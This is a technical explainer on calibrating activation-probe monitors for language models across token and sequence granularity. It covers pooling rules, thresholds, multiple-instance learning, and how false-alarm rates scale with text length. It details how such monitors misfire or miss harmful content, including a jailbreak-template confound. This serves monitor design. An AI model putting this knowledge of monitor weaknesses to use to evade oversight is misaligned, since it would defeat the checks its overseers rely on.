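# Calibrating probes trained on tokens and deployed on sequences, or the reverse

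## Probes, tokens, sequences and thresholds

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a language model's internal activations and estimates whether some property is present, for instance that a user wants help with a cyberattack. Developers use probes as monitors mainly because they take little compute. The model already computes its activations to generate text, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than monitors that are themselves language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed the probes deployed against cyber misuse in Gemini, and the production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a linear probe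 as its first stage.

A recurring problem with these monitors is granularity mismatch, in which a developer fits a probe on one unit of text and applies it to another. They may fit it on single tokens and then use it to judge whole conversations, or fit it on whole conversations and then use it to judge each token as it appears. The code runs either way, but a threshold that gave one false alarm in a hundred on the first unit can give a very different rate on the second.

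### Activations and the token score

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called the token's activation. McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, where each vector has 8,192 entries. Probes usually read the residual stream, which *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes as the running sum to which every block of the network writes. Because the model processes text from left to right, a token's vector depends on the token and everything before it. A probe can therefore reasonably give the word "it" a high score if the previous sentence was about a bomb.

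A linear probe is logistic regression on these vectors. For the activation $x_t$ of token $t$ it computes

$$s_t = w \cdot x_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(s_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_t}},$$

where $w$ holds one weight per entry of the vector and $b$ is a constant. The number $s_t$ is the token score. It is a logit, meaning the logarithm of the odds, so a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 to about 0.88 and a score of −2 to about 0.12. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy $-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$ over examples with labels $y$ of 0 or 1, a penalty that grows the more confidently the probe is wrong. Some probes put more machinery in front of this last step. In the cyber probe of Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a small recurrent network keeps a running summary $u_t$ of the conversation,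 and the token score is $w \cdot u_t + b$.

### Pooling rules

A text of $n$ tokens has $n$ token scores, and a verdict on the text needs one number. The pooling rule is the function that produces it, and its output is the sequence score. Take a text of ten tokens with the scores

−2, −1, −2, −1, −2, **5**, −1, −2, −1, −2

and a monitor that raises an alarm when the sequence score is above 0.

| Pooling rule | Sequence score | Value here | Alarm |
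|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ | −0.90 | no |
| Last token | $s_n$ | −2.00 | no |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 5.00 | yes |
| Maximum of windowed means, width $k=3$ | $\max_i \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=i}^{i+k-1} s_t$ | 0.67 | yes |
| Exponential moving average, $\alpha=0.5$ | $\max_t m_t$, with $m_t=\alpha s_t+(1-\alpha)m_{t-1}$ and $m_0=0$ | 1.69 | yes |
| Softmax, temperature $\varphi=5$ | $\sum_t a_t s_t$, with $a_t \propto e^{s_t/\varphi}$ | 0.39 | yes |
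| Attention | $\sum_t a_t\,(v\cdot x_t)$, with $a_t \propto e^{q\cdot x_t}$ | depends on $q$ and $v$ | |

The mean gives the text a probability of 0.29 and the maximum gives it 0.99, from the same weights and tokens. Which is right depends on the sixth token. It may be the only place where a long, dull message names a nerve agent. In that case the positive-token share, the fraction of tokens in a positive text that carry the property, is one in ten, and the other nine tokens have pulled the mean too low. Or the probe may have reacted to a stray word. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe classed a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed "emergency".

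The rules in the lower half of the table fall between these extremes, and their results depend on their settings. A window of four tokens still gives an alarm here (0.25), but a window of five does not (−0.20). The softmax rule becomes the mean at very high temperatures and the maximum at very low ones. Unlike the other rules, attention weighting uses a learned vector $q$ to set how much each token counts, while a second vector $v$ scores the token. A token can therefore score high but carry little weight. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the word "jammer" scored as high-stakes, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

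Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced the moving average in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* because mean probes did worse on long inputs, where the dangerous part may be a tiny fraction of the text. They average the probabilities $p_t$, whereas Kramár and colleagues apply the same rule to raw scores. On the ten tokens above, the average of probabilities peaks at 0.58 and the average of raw scores peaks at a logit of 1.69, which is a probability of 0.84, so a threshold chosen for one won't work for the other.

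No pooling rule is best in every setting. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes consistently performed badly, but EleutherAI, a research group, found that they beat mean probes on one collection of datasets and lost to them on another. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content.

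For a linear probe, the mean of the token scores equals the score of the mean activation:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (w\cdot x_t+b) = w\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t x_t\Big)+b.$$

So a developer can quickly fit $w$ on one averaged vector per text and also apply the same $w$ to any individual token's vector. This makes it very easy to move a probe between texts and tokens.

### Thresholds and error rates

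Choosing a threshold $\tau$ turns a probe into a monitor, which raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds $\tau$. The true-positive rate is the share of positive cases that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that do. Both rates depend on whether a case is a token or a whole text. The token-level false-positive rate is the share of tokens in benign texts that score above $\tau$. The sequence-level false-positive rate is the share of benign texts that raise an alarm.

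If a monitor raises an alarm on any token scoring above $\tau$, and 100 tokens do so across 100 benign texts of 1,000 tokens each, the token-level false-positive rate is 0.1%. The sequence-level rate is 1% if all 100 tokens are in one text and 100% if each text contains one. Real texts fall between these extremes, depending on the within-sequence correlation, which is the tendency of token scores in the same text to be similar. This correlation arises because the tokens share a topic and neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context. It also makes a thousand tokens from one conversation much weaker evidence about a probe than a thousand tokens from a thousand conversations. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) similarly warn that confidence intervals for their test data are too narrow if they treat answers as independent, because the answers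 come in groups of about seven per question.

Researchers report the AUROC to compare probes without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as $\tau$ varies. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, define it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They prefer it to accuracy because accuracy needs a fixed threshold, and they see none that is comparable across ways of fitting a probe or between familiar and unfamiliar data. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 3 to every score leaves it unchanged but changes which examples a threshold of 0 flags. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still be a poor monitor. McKenzie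 and colleagues' probes averaged above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes cases.

The base rate, the share of units that are truly positive, also changes with the unit. Alfano and colleagues split conversations into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. In their main test set, 45% of conversations contain something harmful, but only 21% of scored chunks are harmful. The base rate in live traffic is far lower. Cunningham and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, but assumed that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of production traffic.

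### Two senses of calibration

"Calibration" has two meanings. Probability calibration means that a probe's probabilities match how often the event occurs, so about 80% of texts that score 0.8 should be positive. Threshold calibration means choosing $\tau$ so that the deployed decision meets a specified error rate, such as raising an alarm on at most 1% of benign conversations.

A probe can have a calibrated threshold without calibrated probabilities, or the reverse. Squaring all of a probe's probabilities and its threshold leaves every alarm unchanged, so the threshold stays calibrated, but a stated 0.8 becomes 0.64 and the probabilities are now wrong. Conversely, perfectly calibrated probabilities don't determine which $\tau$ gives a 1% false-positive rate, because that depends on how the benign scores are distributed.

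McKenzie and colleagues plotted their probes' predicted probabilities against outcomes and found that the probes mostly underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels. Their two-stage system sends uncertain cases to a stronger model, and they therefore selected the cases nearest the median score rather than those nearest 0.5. A LessWrong post on the work, *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, adds that such a bias need not matter for filtering but would need correcting where the decision reaches a user.

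### Four choices that should share a unit

Four choices fix what an alarm means, and each of them has a unit:

1. the label, which may apply to a token, a chunk, a turn or a whole conversation;
2. the pooling rule in training, which determines what the probe's weights fit;
3. the data on which the developer set the threshold;
4. the deployed decision, such as blocking a prompt or stopping a response halfway through.

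The unit of the training label varies a good deal between probes. Of seven recent probes that Alfano and colleagues compare, one learned from token labels, two from chunk labels, three from turn labels and one from whole-conversation labels. Their own probe learns from chunks, with a training loss that gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens in each. They set the final threshold on whole conversations, so that at most 1% or 5% of benign ones raise an alarm. They chose this unit because a single false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. The label and the threshold therefore have different units, but the threshold and the decision have the same one, and the false-alarm rate depends on whether those two match.

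Other designs leave a gap between how a probe is set up and how it is tested. Cunningham and colleagues fit their moving-average probe on the mean of a prompt and then scored it by a maximum. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on short prompts and tested them on, among other things, prompts that average more than 900,000 tokens.

A probe trained on tokens and used on sequences can raise a false alarm at any token, so long benign texts trigger it more often than short ones. When a probe is trained on sequences and used on tokens, the token scores vary more than the averages used to set its threshold, so it can fire on an isolated token or miss a property that shows only over a whole passage.

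*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) has a small example of the second kind. It applies a probe for errors at each position in a text, using the mean of all activations so far. A clean text's score may briefly rise above the threshold near the start, when the mean covers few tokens, and then settle below it. Someone who scores only the finished text misses this rise, but a streaming monitor that scores each token as the model generates it and acts at the first alarm would stop the response.

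Changing the threshold does not always restore performance. Sadeghi and Becker fitted probes for truthfulness and sentiment at the last token of each text, then scored every token with the same kind of probe and kept the maximum. AUROC fell by between 0.04 and 0.10 across three models. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so no choice of $\tau$ can recover that loss. They did not refit the probes on all token positions, so the result is evidence against applying a last-token probe to every token, but it does not show how well the maximum would work with weights fitted for it.

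Monitors that read long texts routinely run into these problems, partly because of cost. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, which is a strong incentive to train on short texts and deploy on long ones. The median test conversation in Alfano and colleagues' data has about 19,000 tokens, and the benign coding sessions they used to check for false alarms have up to 1.02 million.

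A small configuration change can also switch the unit. In Khatri's software for running probes on live models, one line sets which positions a probe reads, such as the last token of the prompt or every generated token. If that line is changed from the first option to the second, a probe that compared one score per request with its threshold may compare thousands, even though its weights and threshold stay the same.

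## Working out what a score estimates from the labels it was trained on

A token score can estimate the probability that the token is harmful or the probability that the whole conversation is, depending on the labels used to train the probe. Some training methods produce scores that estimate neither. Most of the recent probes that Alfano and colleagues compared were trained on labels for text longer than a single token, so their token scores need to be interpreted before anyone sets a threshold on them.

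The theory for this comes from multiple-instance learning, where each label applies to a group ("bag") of items ("instances") rather than to a single item. For a probe, the bag is a text and the instances are its tokens' activations.

### The standard assumption and noisy-or

Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, introduced the problem with a story about a locksmith. Each member of staff hands over a key chain on which one key opens the supply room. The locksmith can't try the keys and has to work out from the chains alone what key shape opens the door. The researchers wanted to predict which molecules smell of musk. A molecule can take many shapes, and perhaps only one of them produces the smell, but people who smell it judge the molecule as a whole.

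They wrote $g(x)$ for the unknown label of an instance and assumed that the label $Y$ of a bag follows from it:

$$Y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g(x_t)=1 \text{ for at least one } t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The standard assumption in multi-instance learning is that a text is harmful if at least one of its tokens is harmful, and harmless otherwise. Foulds and Frank point out in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions* that this assumption is asymmetric, so it matters which label counts as positive. A developer therefore learns much more about the tokens from a benign label than from a harmful one. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a benign label means that all 1,000 are harmless, while a harmful label means only that at least one is harmful.

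The noisy-or formula is the probabilistic version. If token $t$ is positive with probability $p_t$, and the tokens are independent, then

$$P(Y=1) = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-p_t).$$

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give $1-0.9\times0.8\times0.5=0.64$. The formula was already standard in the 1980s in work on Bayesian networks, which model how uncertain events depend on one another. Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) adopted it for multiple-instance learning in their Diverse Density framework. *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning* (Peng and Zhang, 2019) presents the framework in this form.

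A developer can use this formula to train a probe with labels only on whole texts. For a benign text, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log\prod_t(1-p_t)=-\sum_t\log(1-p_t)$, the same as the loss from labelling every token 0. For a harmful text, the loss is $-\log P(Y=1)$, and a single token at 0.99 brings it down to about 0.01 or less. Detecting the other harmful tokens in that text then barely reduces the loss.

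Noisy-or assumes that tokens are independent, which is a poor description of them. Suppose that each of 1,000 tokens has a 0.001 probability of being positive. Noisy-or gives the text a probability of 0.63, but if the tokens are always all positive or all negative together, the right answer is 0.001. Without knowing the within-sequence correlation, we can say only that the answer lies between the largest $p_t$ and the sum of all the $p_t$, or 1 if the sum is larger.

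### When no single token is positive

Some properties belong to a combination of parts. Foulds and Frank give the example of sorting photographs into deserts, seas and beaches. Sand alone suggests a desert and water alone suggests the sea, so no single patch identifies a beach. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a traffic jam, which takes many cars, each unremarkable by itself.

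Weaker assumptions cover such cases. Foulds and Frank review a hierarchy of them from *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems*, by Weidmann, Frank and Pfahringer. The first level requires at least one instance of each of several kinds, the next a minimum number of each, and the last a number within a range. Foulds and Frank also describe the collective assumption, under which every instance contributes equally and the bag's probability is the mean of the instance probabilities. Someone who averages a probe's token probabilities and reads the result as the probability that the text is harmful is making the collective assumption, perhaps without meaning to.

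The problem is somewhat smaller in language models, because a token's activation depends on everything before it. In a story that mentions sand and then water, the activation at "water" may reflect both, so the story may contain a positive activation even though it contains no positive word. This happens only if the model has combined the two facts by that point, and only at that token and later ones. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example "The city of Riga is in Latvia", where nothing is true or false until "Latvia".

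The assumption that a benign text contains only negative tokens can also fail. A news report about a chemical attack may name a nerve agent several times. The assumption is false for this report if "positive" means that a token mentions a nerve agent, but it holds if "positive" means that a token belongs to instructions for making one. The text label doesn't determine which of these properties a probe will learn to detect.

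### What copied labels teach

The simplest way to get token labels is to copy the label of the text onto every token in it and run ordinary logistic regression. Consider all the training tokens that share some activation $x$, and let $c$ be the fraction of them that come from positive texts. If the probe outputs $p$ for these tokens, their average loss is

$$-c\log p-(1-c)\log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $p=c$. So the best possible output is

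$$c(x)=P(\text{the text is positive}\mid \text{this token's activation is }x).$$

The score estimates a property of the text, given the tokens the model has processed so far, so it can be high at a token that is itself harmless.

Suppose that 300 harmful and 300 harmless conversations open with "Hi, I need some help with chemistry". The model has processed the same text in both groups up to this point, so its activations over these words are identical. Half of the copies are labeled 1 and half are labeled 0, so the loss is lowest at $p=0.5$, a token score of 0. A better probe or a larger dataset can't improve on this. If a developer then sets the alarm threshold at 0.5, small errors in the fit determine whether "Hi" raises an alarm.

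The same thing happens, less exactly, to all the filler in harmful texts. Let $\pi$ be the share of training tokens that come from positive texts and $\rho$ the positive-token share within those texts. Assume for now that harmless tokens look the same in both kinds of text. A harmless token then comes from a positive text with probability

$$\kappa=\frac{\pi(1-\rho)}{1-\pi\rho},$$

and if $r(x)$ is the probability that a token with activation $x$ is itself positive,

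$$c(x)=\kappa+(1-\kappa)\,r(x).$$

With balanced data and a positive-token share of 5%, $\kappa$ is 0.487. A token that is certainly harmless should score 0.487, one with a 50% chance of being harmful should score 0.744, and one with a 2.5% chance should score 0.5. Since 2.5% is the base rate of positive tokens in the data, a threshold of 0.5 flags every token that is more likely than average to be harmful.

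Text length also matters because $\pi$ is calculated over tokens. If the harmful training texts are nine times as long as the benign ones, 90% of tokens carry the label 1 and harmless filler scores about 0.9. Foulds and Frank describe MIWrapper, a method that avoids this by weighting instances so that every bag has the same total weight.

Since $c$ rises with $r$, a probe trained on copied labels can still rank tokens correctly. *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2014) proves a more general version of this, assuming that every negative instance has probability at least $\gamma>0$ of coming from a negative bag. Positive instances then have $c=1$ and negative ones have $c\le 1-\gamma$, so a classifier that learns $c$ accurately enough ranks them correctly. To turn the ranking into decisions, the developer needs a threshold between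 $1-\gamma$ and 1, but $\gamma$ is usually unknown.

Their simulation shows that a classifier can rank points well and still classify them inaccurately. They drew points from two overlapping clusters, used a straight line between the clusters as the true boundary, and mislabeled negative points with probability $1-\gamma$. With enough data, a linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95, but at $\gamma=0.1$ its accuracy stayed below 50.2% no matter how much data they added. Nine in ten negative points had the label 1, so the classifier classified nearly every point as positive at its default threshold.

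They found the same pattern on real images, where copying labels gave poor accuracy but matched the best specialised methods on AUROC. This probably explains much of the method's bad reputation, since Dietterich and colleagues were measuring accuracy when they reported that algorithms which ignore the multiple-instance problem perform very poorly.

The condition on $\gamma$ is easy to break. Doran and Ray give the example of learning what a spoon is from pictures in which spoons and forks always appear together, so the labels can't separate the two. A probe can have the same problem with a jailbreak template, a stock preamble meant to get around a model's refusals. If the template occurs only in the harmful training texts, every token of it gets a score near 1, and the probe will flag a harmless question inside the same template. Adding such questions to the benign data fixes the problem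 for that template.

The derivation assumes a classifier flexible enough to output $c(x)$ everywhere, but a linear probe can only approximate it. *Multi Instance Learning For Unbalanced Data* (2018) reports that known problems with copied labels in linear classifiers are significantly less likely in neural networks. Since most probes are linear, these problems remain a concern for them.

Harmless tokens have different activations in harmful and harmless conversations. After a request for a bomb recipe, even the word "the" has an activation that reflects the request, and copying the conversation's label to every token teaches the probe to score that word highly. The high score is correct as a forecast about the conversation, but wrong if someone wants to mark the harmful passage.

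This limits attempts to recover token probabilities from text labels. The equation above gives $r=(c-\kappa)/(1-\kappa)$, which a developer could use if they knew the positive-token share. Peng and Zhang prove a related result for training. They treat every instance as positive, then correct the loss using instances from negative bags, weighted by the overall share of negatives. On average, the corrected loss equals the loss computed with true instance labels, and in their experiments on images and newsgroup posts, the results were similar to training on those labels. But they assume that instances are independent and that negative instances have the same distribution in positive and negative bags. Activations violate both assumptions.

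### Accuracy on texts and accuracy on tokens

A probe can classify every text correctly and still miss nearly all the positive tokens. Suppose we have 100 harmful and 100 benign texts of 1,000 tokens each, with 20 positive tokens in every harmful text, and we flag a text if any of its tokens scores above a threshold. Probe A scores above the threshold on one positive token in each harmful text and nowhere else. Probe B scores above it on all 20 positive tokens in each harmful text, but also on one token in every benign text.

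| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts classified correctly | 100% | 50% |
| Positive tokens found | 5% | 100% |
| Tokens classified correctly | 99.05% | 99.95% |

Probe A is the better monitor for finished texts, but it is bad at highlighting what a reviewer should read. It may also be a bad streaming monitor, since the one token it detects could be the last of the 20. Probe B is better on both token measures but useless as an alarm on whole texts. Carbonneau and colleagues make the same point with a classifier that mislabels 1% of the instances in each negative bag, so its accuracy is 99% on negative instances and 0% on negative bags.

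Training can easily produce something like probe A. If the loss depends only on the maximum token score, only the top-scoring token affects the update. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (McFee, Salamon and Bello, 2018) notes that early in training, when scores are essentially random, the model therefore learns from one arbitrary instance per bag. Later, once one token in each harmful text reliably scores high, detecting the other harmful tokens would barely reduce the loss.

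How often instance accuracy and bag accuracy disagree in practice has to be measured. Vanwinckelen (2017) compares them in *Towards Declarative Statistical Inference*, in work first published with colleagues in 2014. The comparison starts with a constructed example in which one instance in seven is positive. One classifier gets 90% of positives and 20% of negatives right, and another gets 20% of positives and 70% of negatives right, so their instance accuracies are 30% and 63%. Which one has the higher bag accuracy depends on how the same instances are grouped. If negative bags hold five instances and positive bags hold one of each kind, the first classifier has the higher bag accuracy, 49% to 30%. If negative bags hold one instance and positive bags hold one positive and five negatives, the second does, 78% to 60%.

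The comparison then ran 14 learning algorithms on images, newsgroup posts and tabular data with known instance labels. In the nine datasets plotted for accuracy, the rank correlation between instance accuracy and bag accuracy ranged from 0.24 to 0.84. For AUROC, the correlation depended heavily on the data. It was negative on three sets of images, between −0.41 and −0.56, so algorithms that ranked bags better tended to rank instances worse. In one of these sets, Diverse Density had the highest AUROC on bags (0.966) but the ninth highest on instances (0.568), while a nearest-neighbour method had the highest on instances (0.833) and the second lowest on bags (0.314). On the newsgroup posts, the correlations were positive, from 0.46 to 0.82.

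Vanwinckelen found that the standard multiple-instance algorithms often picked out one clearly positive instance per bag and missed others, as probe A does. These are older algorithms with default settings, and none of them uses a language model's activations, so the gap may well differ in size for probes. The text results are also milder than the image results. Still, a developer who picks the probe with the best AUROC on whole texts has little reason to expect it to be the best one for tokens too, unless they check on at least some token-labeled texts.

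### Pooling scores and pooling activations

A linear probe produces the same score whether one averages its token scores or scores the average activation. But training on averages and training on tokens with copied labels are not interchangeable, because the two methods fit different weights.

Suppose that an activation has a single entry, which is 1 at harmful tokens and 0 elsewhere, and that one token in 100 is harmful in the harmful texts. If the probe is trained on tokens with copied labels and balanced data, filler tokens should score about −0.01, since they are almost equally common in both kinds of text. If the probe is instead trained on averages, it needs a large weight, because the harmful texts average 0.01 and the benign ones average 0. With $w=1{,}000$ and $b=-5$, it scores harmful texts at 5 and benign texts at −5, which separates them well. On single tokens, the same probe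 scores filler at −5 and a harmful token at 995. A token whose entry is 0.1, perhaps because of an odd word, scores 95.

Here the text's log-odds are the mean of the token scores, so each token contributes $s_t/n$. The value $\sigma(s_t)$ is the probability the probe would give a text whose average activation matched that token's activation. No such text occurs in training, and a score of 95 is no evidence that the token is harmful.

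If the classifier is non-linear, the order of pooling and scoring also matters. Suppose a probe computes $\max(0,h)-1$ from some feature $h$ of the activation, and a text has two tokens with $h=3$ and $h=-3$. Scoring each token first gives 2 and −1, which average to 0.5. Averaging $h$ first gives 0, which scores −1. At a threshold of 0, only scoring before pooling raises an alarm. McFee and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on pooled features may work well on bags but doesn't directly provide a classifier for instances.

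Pooling activations has an advantage over pooling scores when a property depends on a combination of features that appear in different tokens. Suppose a probe for beaches adds two activation entries, one for sand and one for water, and subtracts 4. If one token has $(3,0)$ and another has $(0,3)$, both score −1, so the maximum token score is −1 and the probe misses the beach. Taking the maximum of each entry first gives $(3,3)$, which scores 2. However, this vector belongs to no token, and a long text that mentions sand on one page and water on another will produce it too, even if it never describes a beach.

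*Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2016) compares the two designs as neural networks. One network scores each instance and pools the scores, and the other pools the features and scores once. The second had better bag accuracy in more cases, but it has no instance classifier. That may suit a developer who only blocks or passes whole texts. A developer who monitors text as it streams would have no score to act on unless they reran the classifier on each partial text.

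Some pooling rules also behave differently at different sequence lengths. McFee and colleagues analyse softmax weighting applied to probabilities at a temperature of 1. Since a probability can't exceed 1, no instance out of $n$ can get more than $e/(e+n-1)$ of the weight. For 1,000 tokens that is 0.27%, under three times an equal share, so the rule is close to a plain mean. A probe trained with this rule on ten tokens effectively uses a different rule when run on thousands.

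Last-token training is an extreme case of pooling, in which the label applies to one position and the probe is trained only on that position. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that truthfulness probes trained this way made confident predictions on earlier tokens such as "the", "city" and "of", before the sentence contained a claim. They also warn that passing a raw score through a sigmoid puts it between 0 and 1 but doesn't make it a calibrated probability.

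Their own method, sAwMIL, uses multiple-instance learning to choose the tokens. It first fits a classifier on bags. It then relabels as positive only the top-scoring tokens in the part of the statement where the claim is settled, and fits an ordinary classifier on the new labels. The developer has to set the fraction of tokens to relabel, which amounts to guessing the share of tokens that are positive. The scores depend on that guess, much as the right threshold for copied labels depends on $\gamma$.

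The table shows what a score estimates for each combination of label and pooling. The entries apply when the training set is large and varied enough for the probe to approach the best fit, and any probabilities are for the training mix of positive and negative texts.

| Label and pooling in training | What the score estimates | Uses it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Token labels, no pooling | The probability that this token is positive | Marking tokens; alarms on texts, with a threshold set on whole texts |
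| Text label copied onto every token | The probability that the text is positive, given the activation at this token | Ranking tokens; forecasting the verdict partway through; a fixed threshold of 0.5 on tokens is unsafe |
| Text label, noisy-or over token probabilities | The probability that this token is positive, if the standard assumption and independence both hold | Alarms on texts; marking tokens after a check against token labels |
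| Text label, maximum token score | For the top token, the probability that the text is positive; for other tokens, nothing definite | Alarms on texts; showing a reviewer one piece of evidence, but not all of it |
| Text label, mean activation, linear probe | For the text, the probability that it is positive; for a token, its contribution to the log-odds | Verdicts on finished texts; showing which tokens moved the score, but not alarms on single tokens |
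| Text label, attention weighting | For the text, the probability that it is positive; for a token, its weight times its value is a contribution | Verdicts on finished texts; showing contributions, but not reading a token's value without its weight |
| Text label, last token only | The probability that the text is positive, given its final activation | Verdicts at the same position as in training |
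| Text label, pooled activations, non-linear classifier | The probability that the text is positive | Verdicts on finished texts, including properties that lie in a combination |

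## Converting a per-token false-positive rate into a per-sequence rate

The simplest way to turn token scores into an alarm for a whole text is to raise the alarm whenever any token scores above the threshold $\tau$. This is equivalent to maximum pooling. Streaming monitors work this way too, including the one in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which checks an output step by step as a model writes it.

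A developer who knows how often benign tokens score above $\tau$ (the token-level false-positive rate, $a$) still needs to know how often benign texts raise an alarm (the sequence-level false-positive rate, $R$). A token is flagged if it scores above $\tau$, and $n$ is the number of tokens in a text. Most of the examples below use $a=0.1\%$ and $n=1{,}000$, so benign texts contain one flagged token on average.

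### If tokens were independent

If tokens are independent, the noisy-or formula gives the sequence-level rate, with $a$ as the probability for every token:

$$R = 1-(1-a)^n \approx 1-e^{-na}.$$

With $a=0.1\%$ and $n=1{,}000$, the sequence-level rate $R$ is 63%. Solving for $a$ gives $a=1-(1-R)^{1/n}$. For the same $n$, a sequence-level rate of 1% therefore requires a token-level rate of about 0.001%, one hundredth of the 0.1% above. Even at that rate, 17% of benign conversations would raise an alarm if each had 19,000 tokens, the median length in Alfano and colleagues' test set.

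The formula applies to any repeated chance of a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses it for monitors of language-model agents. If each chance has a false-positive rate of 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm is 23% over five chances, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. In Gao's setting, a chance can be a whole attempt at a task, so a threshold that is right for single responses may still be wrong for a task that takes twenty responses.

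Readers can easily mistake a published per-token rate for a per-response rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tests detectors that watch for the first made-up token in a response. Their false-alarm rate is 1% per token, or one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens on average. The responses have about 120 tokens, so if false alarms were independent across tokens, about 70% of responses without hallucinations would raise at least one. Itkin estimates that a rate of 1% per response would require a per-token rate near 0.01%. Even at 1% per token, the detectors miss more than two thirds of hallucination onsets.

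Length raises the detection rate as well as the false-positive rate. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, study responses in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches a limit of 4,096 tokens. One of their baselines flags each token at random with a fixed probability, regardless of the text. With a probability of about 0.01%, it flags 5% of healthy responses. It also flags 29% to 35% of the looping responses, depending on the model, because they are longer.

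The same baseline has an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90. If all token scores are independent draws from one distribution, the highest score in a pair of texts is equally likely to fall on any token, so a text of $n_1$ tokens has a higher maximum score than a text of $n_2$ tokens with probability $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. For 4,096 tokens against 500, this probability is 0.89. A monitor that takes the maximum can therefore have a good AUROC just because positive texts are longer.

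### Bounds that hold under any dependence

Tokens in a text are not independent, so, as with noisy-or, only limits are certain. For texts of equal length, Gao gives them as

$$a \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min(1,\,na).$$

The per-sequence rate is at its lower limit when each text has either all of its tokens flagged or none, and at its upper limit when no text has more than one flagged token. In the example, the limits are 0.1% and 100%. Independence gives 63%, so it is not the worst case.

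Counting the flagged tokens in two ways shows what is missing. The average benign text has $na$ of them. If the texts that raise an alarm have $m$ flagged tokens each on average, the average over all texts is also $Rm$. So

$$R=\frac{na}{m}.$$

The token-level rate fixes the numerator and says nothing about $m$. Anything that packs flagged tokens into fewer texts raises $m$ and lowers $R$.

If lengths vary, the identity and the upper limit still hold with the mean length in place of $n$, but the lower limit fails. For example, a dataset might contain 999 texts of 100 tokens each and one text of 100,100 tokens, with 2,000 flagged tokens in the long text and none in the others. The token-level rate is then 1%, but only 0.1% of texts raise an alarm.

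### False alarms that come in runs

False positives often cluster within a sequence. If a character in a novel picks up a detonator, the probe's scores may stay high until the scene turns to something else.

Suppose false alarms come in runs of ten, and the runs start independently. The average text still has one flagged token, but only 0.1 runs. The probability of no runs is about $e^{-0.1}$, so $R$ is 9.5% instead of 63%.

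Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and market crashes, has a general version of this. Take a series whose statistical behaviour doesn't change along its length, and raise the threshold as $n$ grows so that $na$ stays near a fixed value. For a wide class of such series, the probability that nothing exceeds the threshold approaches $e^{-\theta na}$, which gives

$$R\approx 1-e^{-\theta na}.$$

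The number $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is called the extremal index. It is 1 for independent tokens and 0.1 when exceedances come in runs of ten. More generally, $1/\theta$ is the mean size of a cluster of exceedances, although *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) notes a counterexample.

A simple model produces such runs by making each value the larger of $\alpha$ times the previous value and a new random shock. The score jumps at an alarming word and then fades, staying above the threshold for a while if the jump was large. *Extremal properties of max-autoregressive moving average processes for modelling extreme river flows* (2024) gives the model's extremal index as $1-\alpha$ and the probability of a cluster of size $j$ as $\alpha^{j-1}(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.9$, the mean cluster size is ten, though most clusters are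 shorter and a few are much longer.

Runs also limit how much a developer gains by requiring several flagged tokens in a row. In the example, requiring two in a row would cut $R$ from 63% to about 0.1% if tokens were independent, but with runs of ten it would stay at 9.5%. De Negri and colleagues tried requiring 16 or 64 in a row, resetting the threshold each time to keep false alarms at 5% of healthy responses. The lower thresholds this allowed made the probes flag more tokens, but the first alarm came no earlier.

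### False alarms concentrated in a few texts

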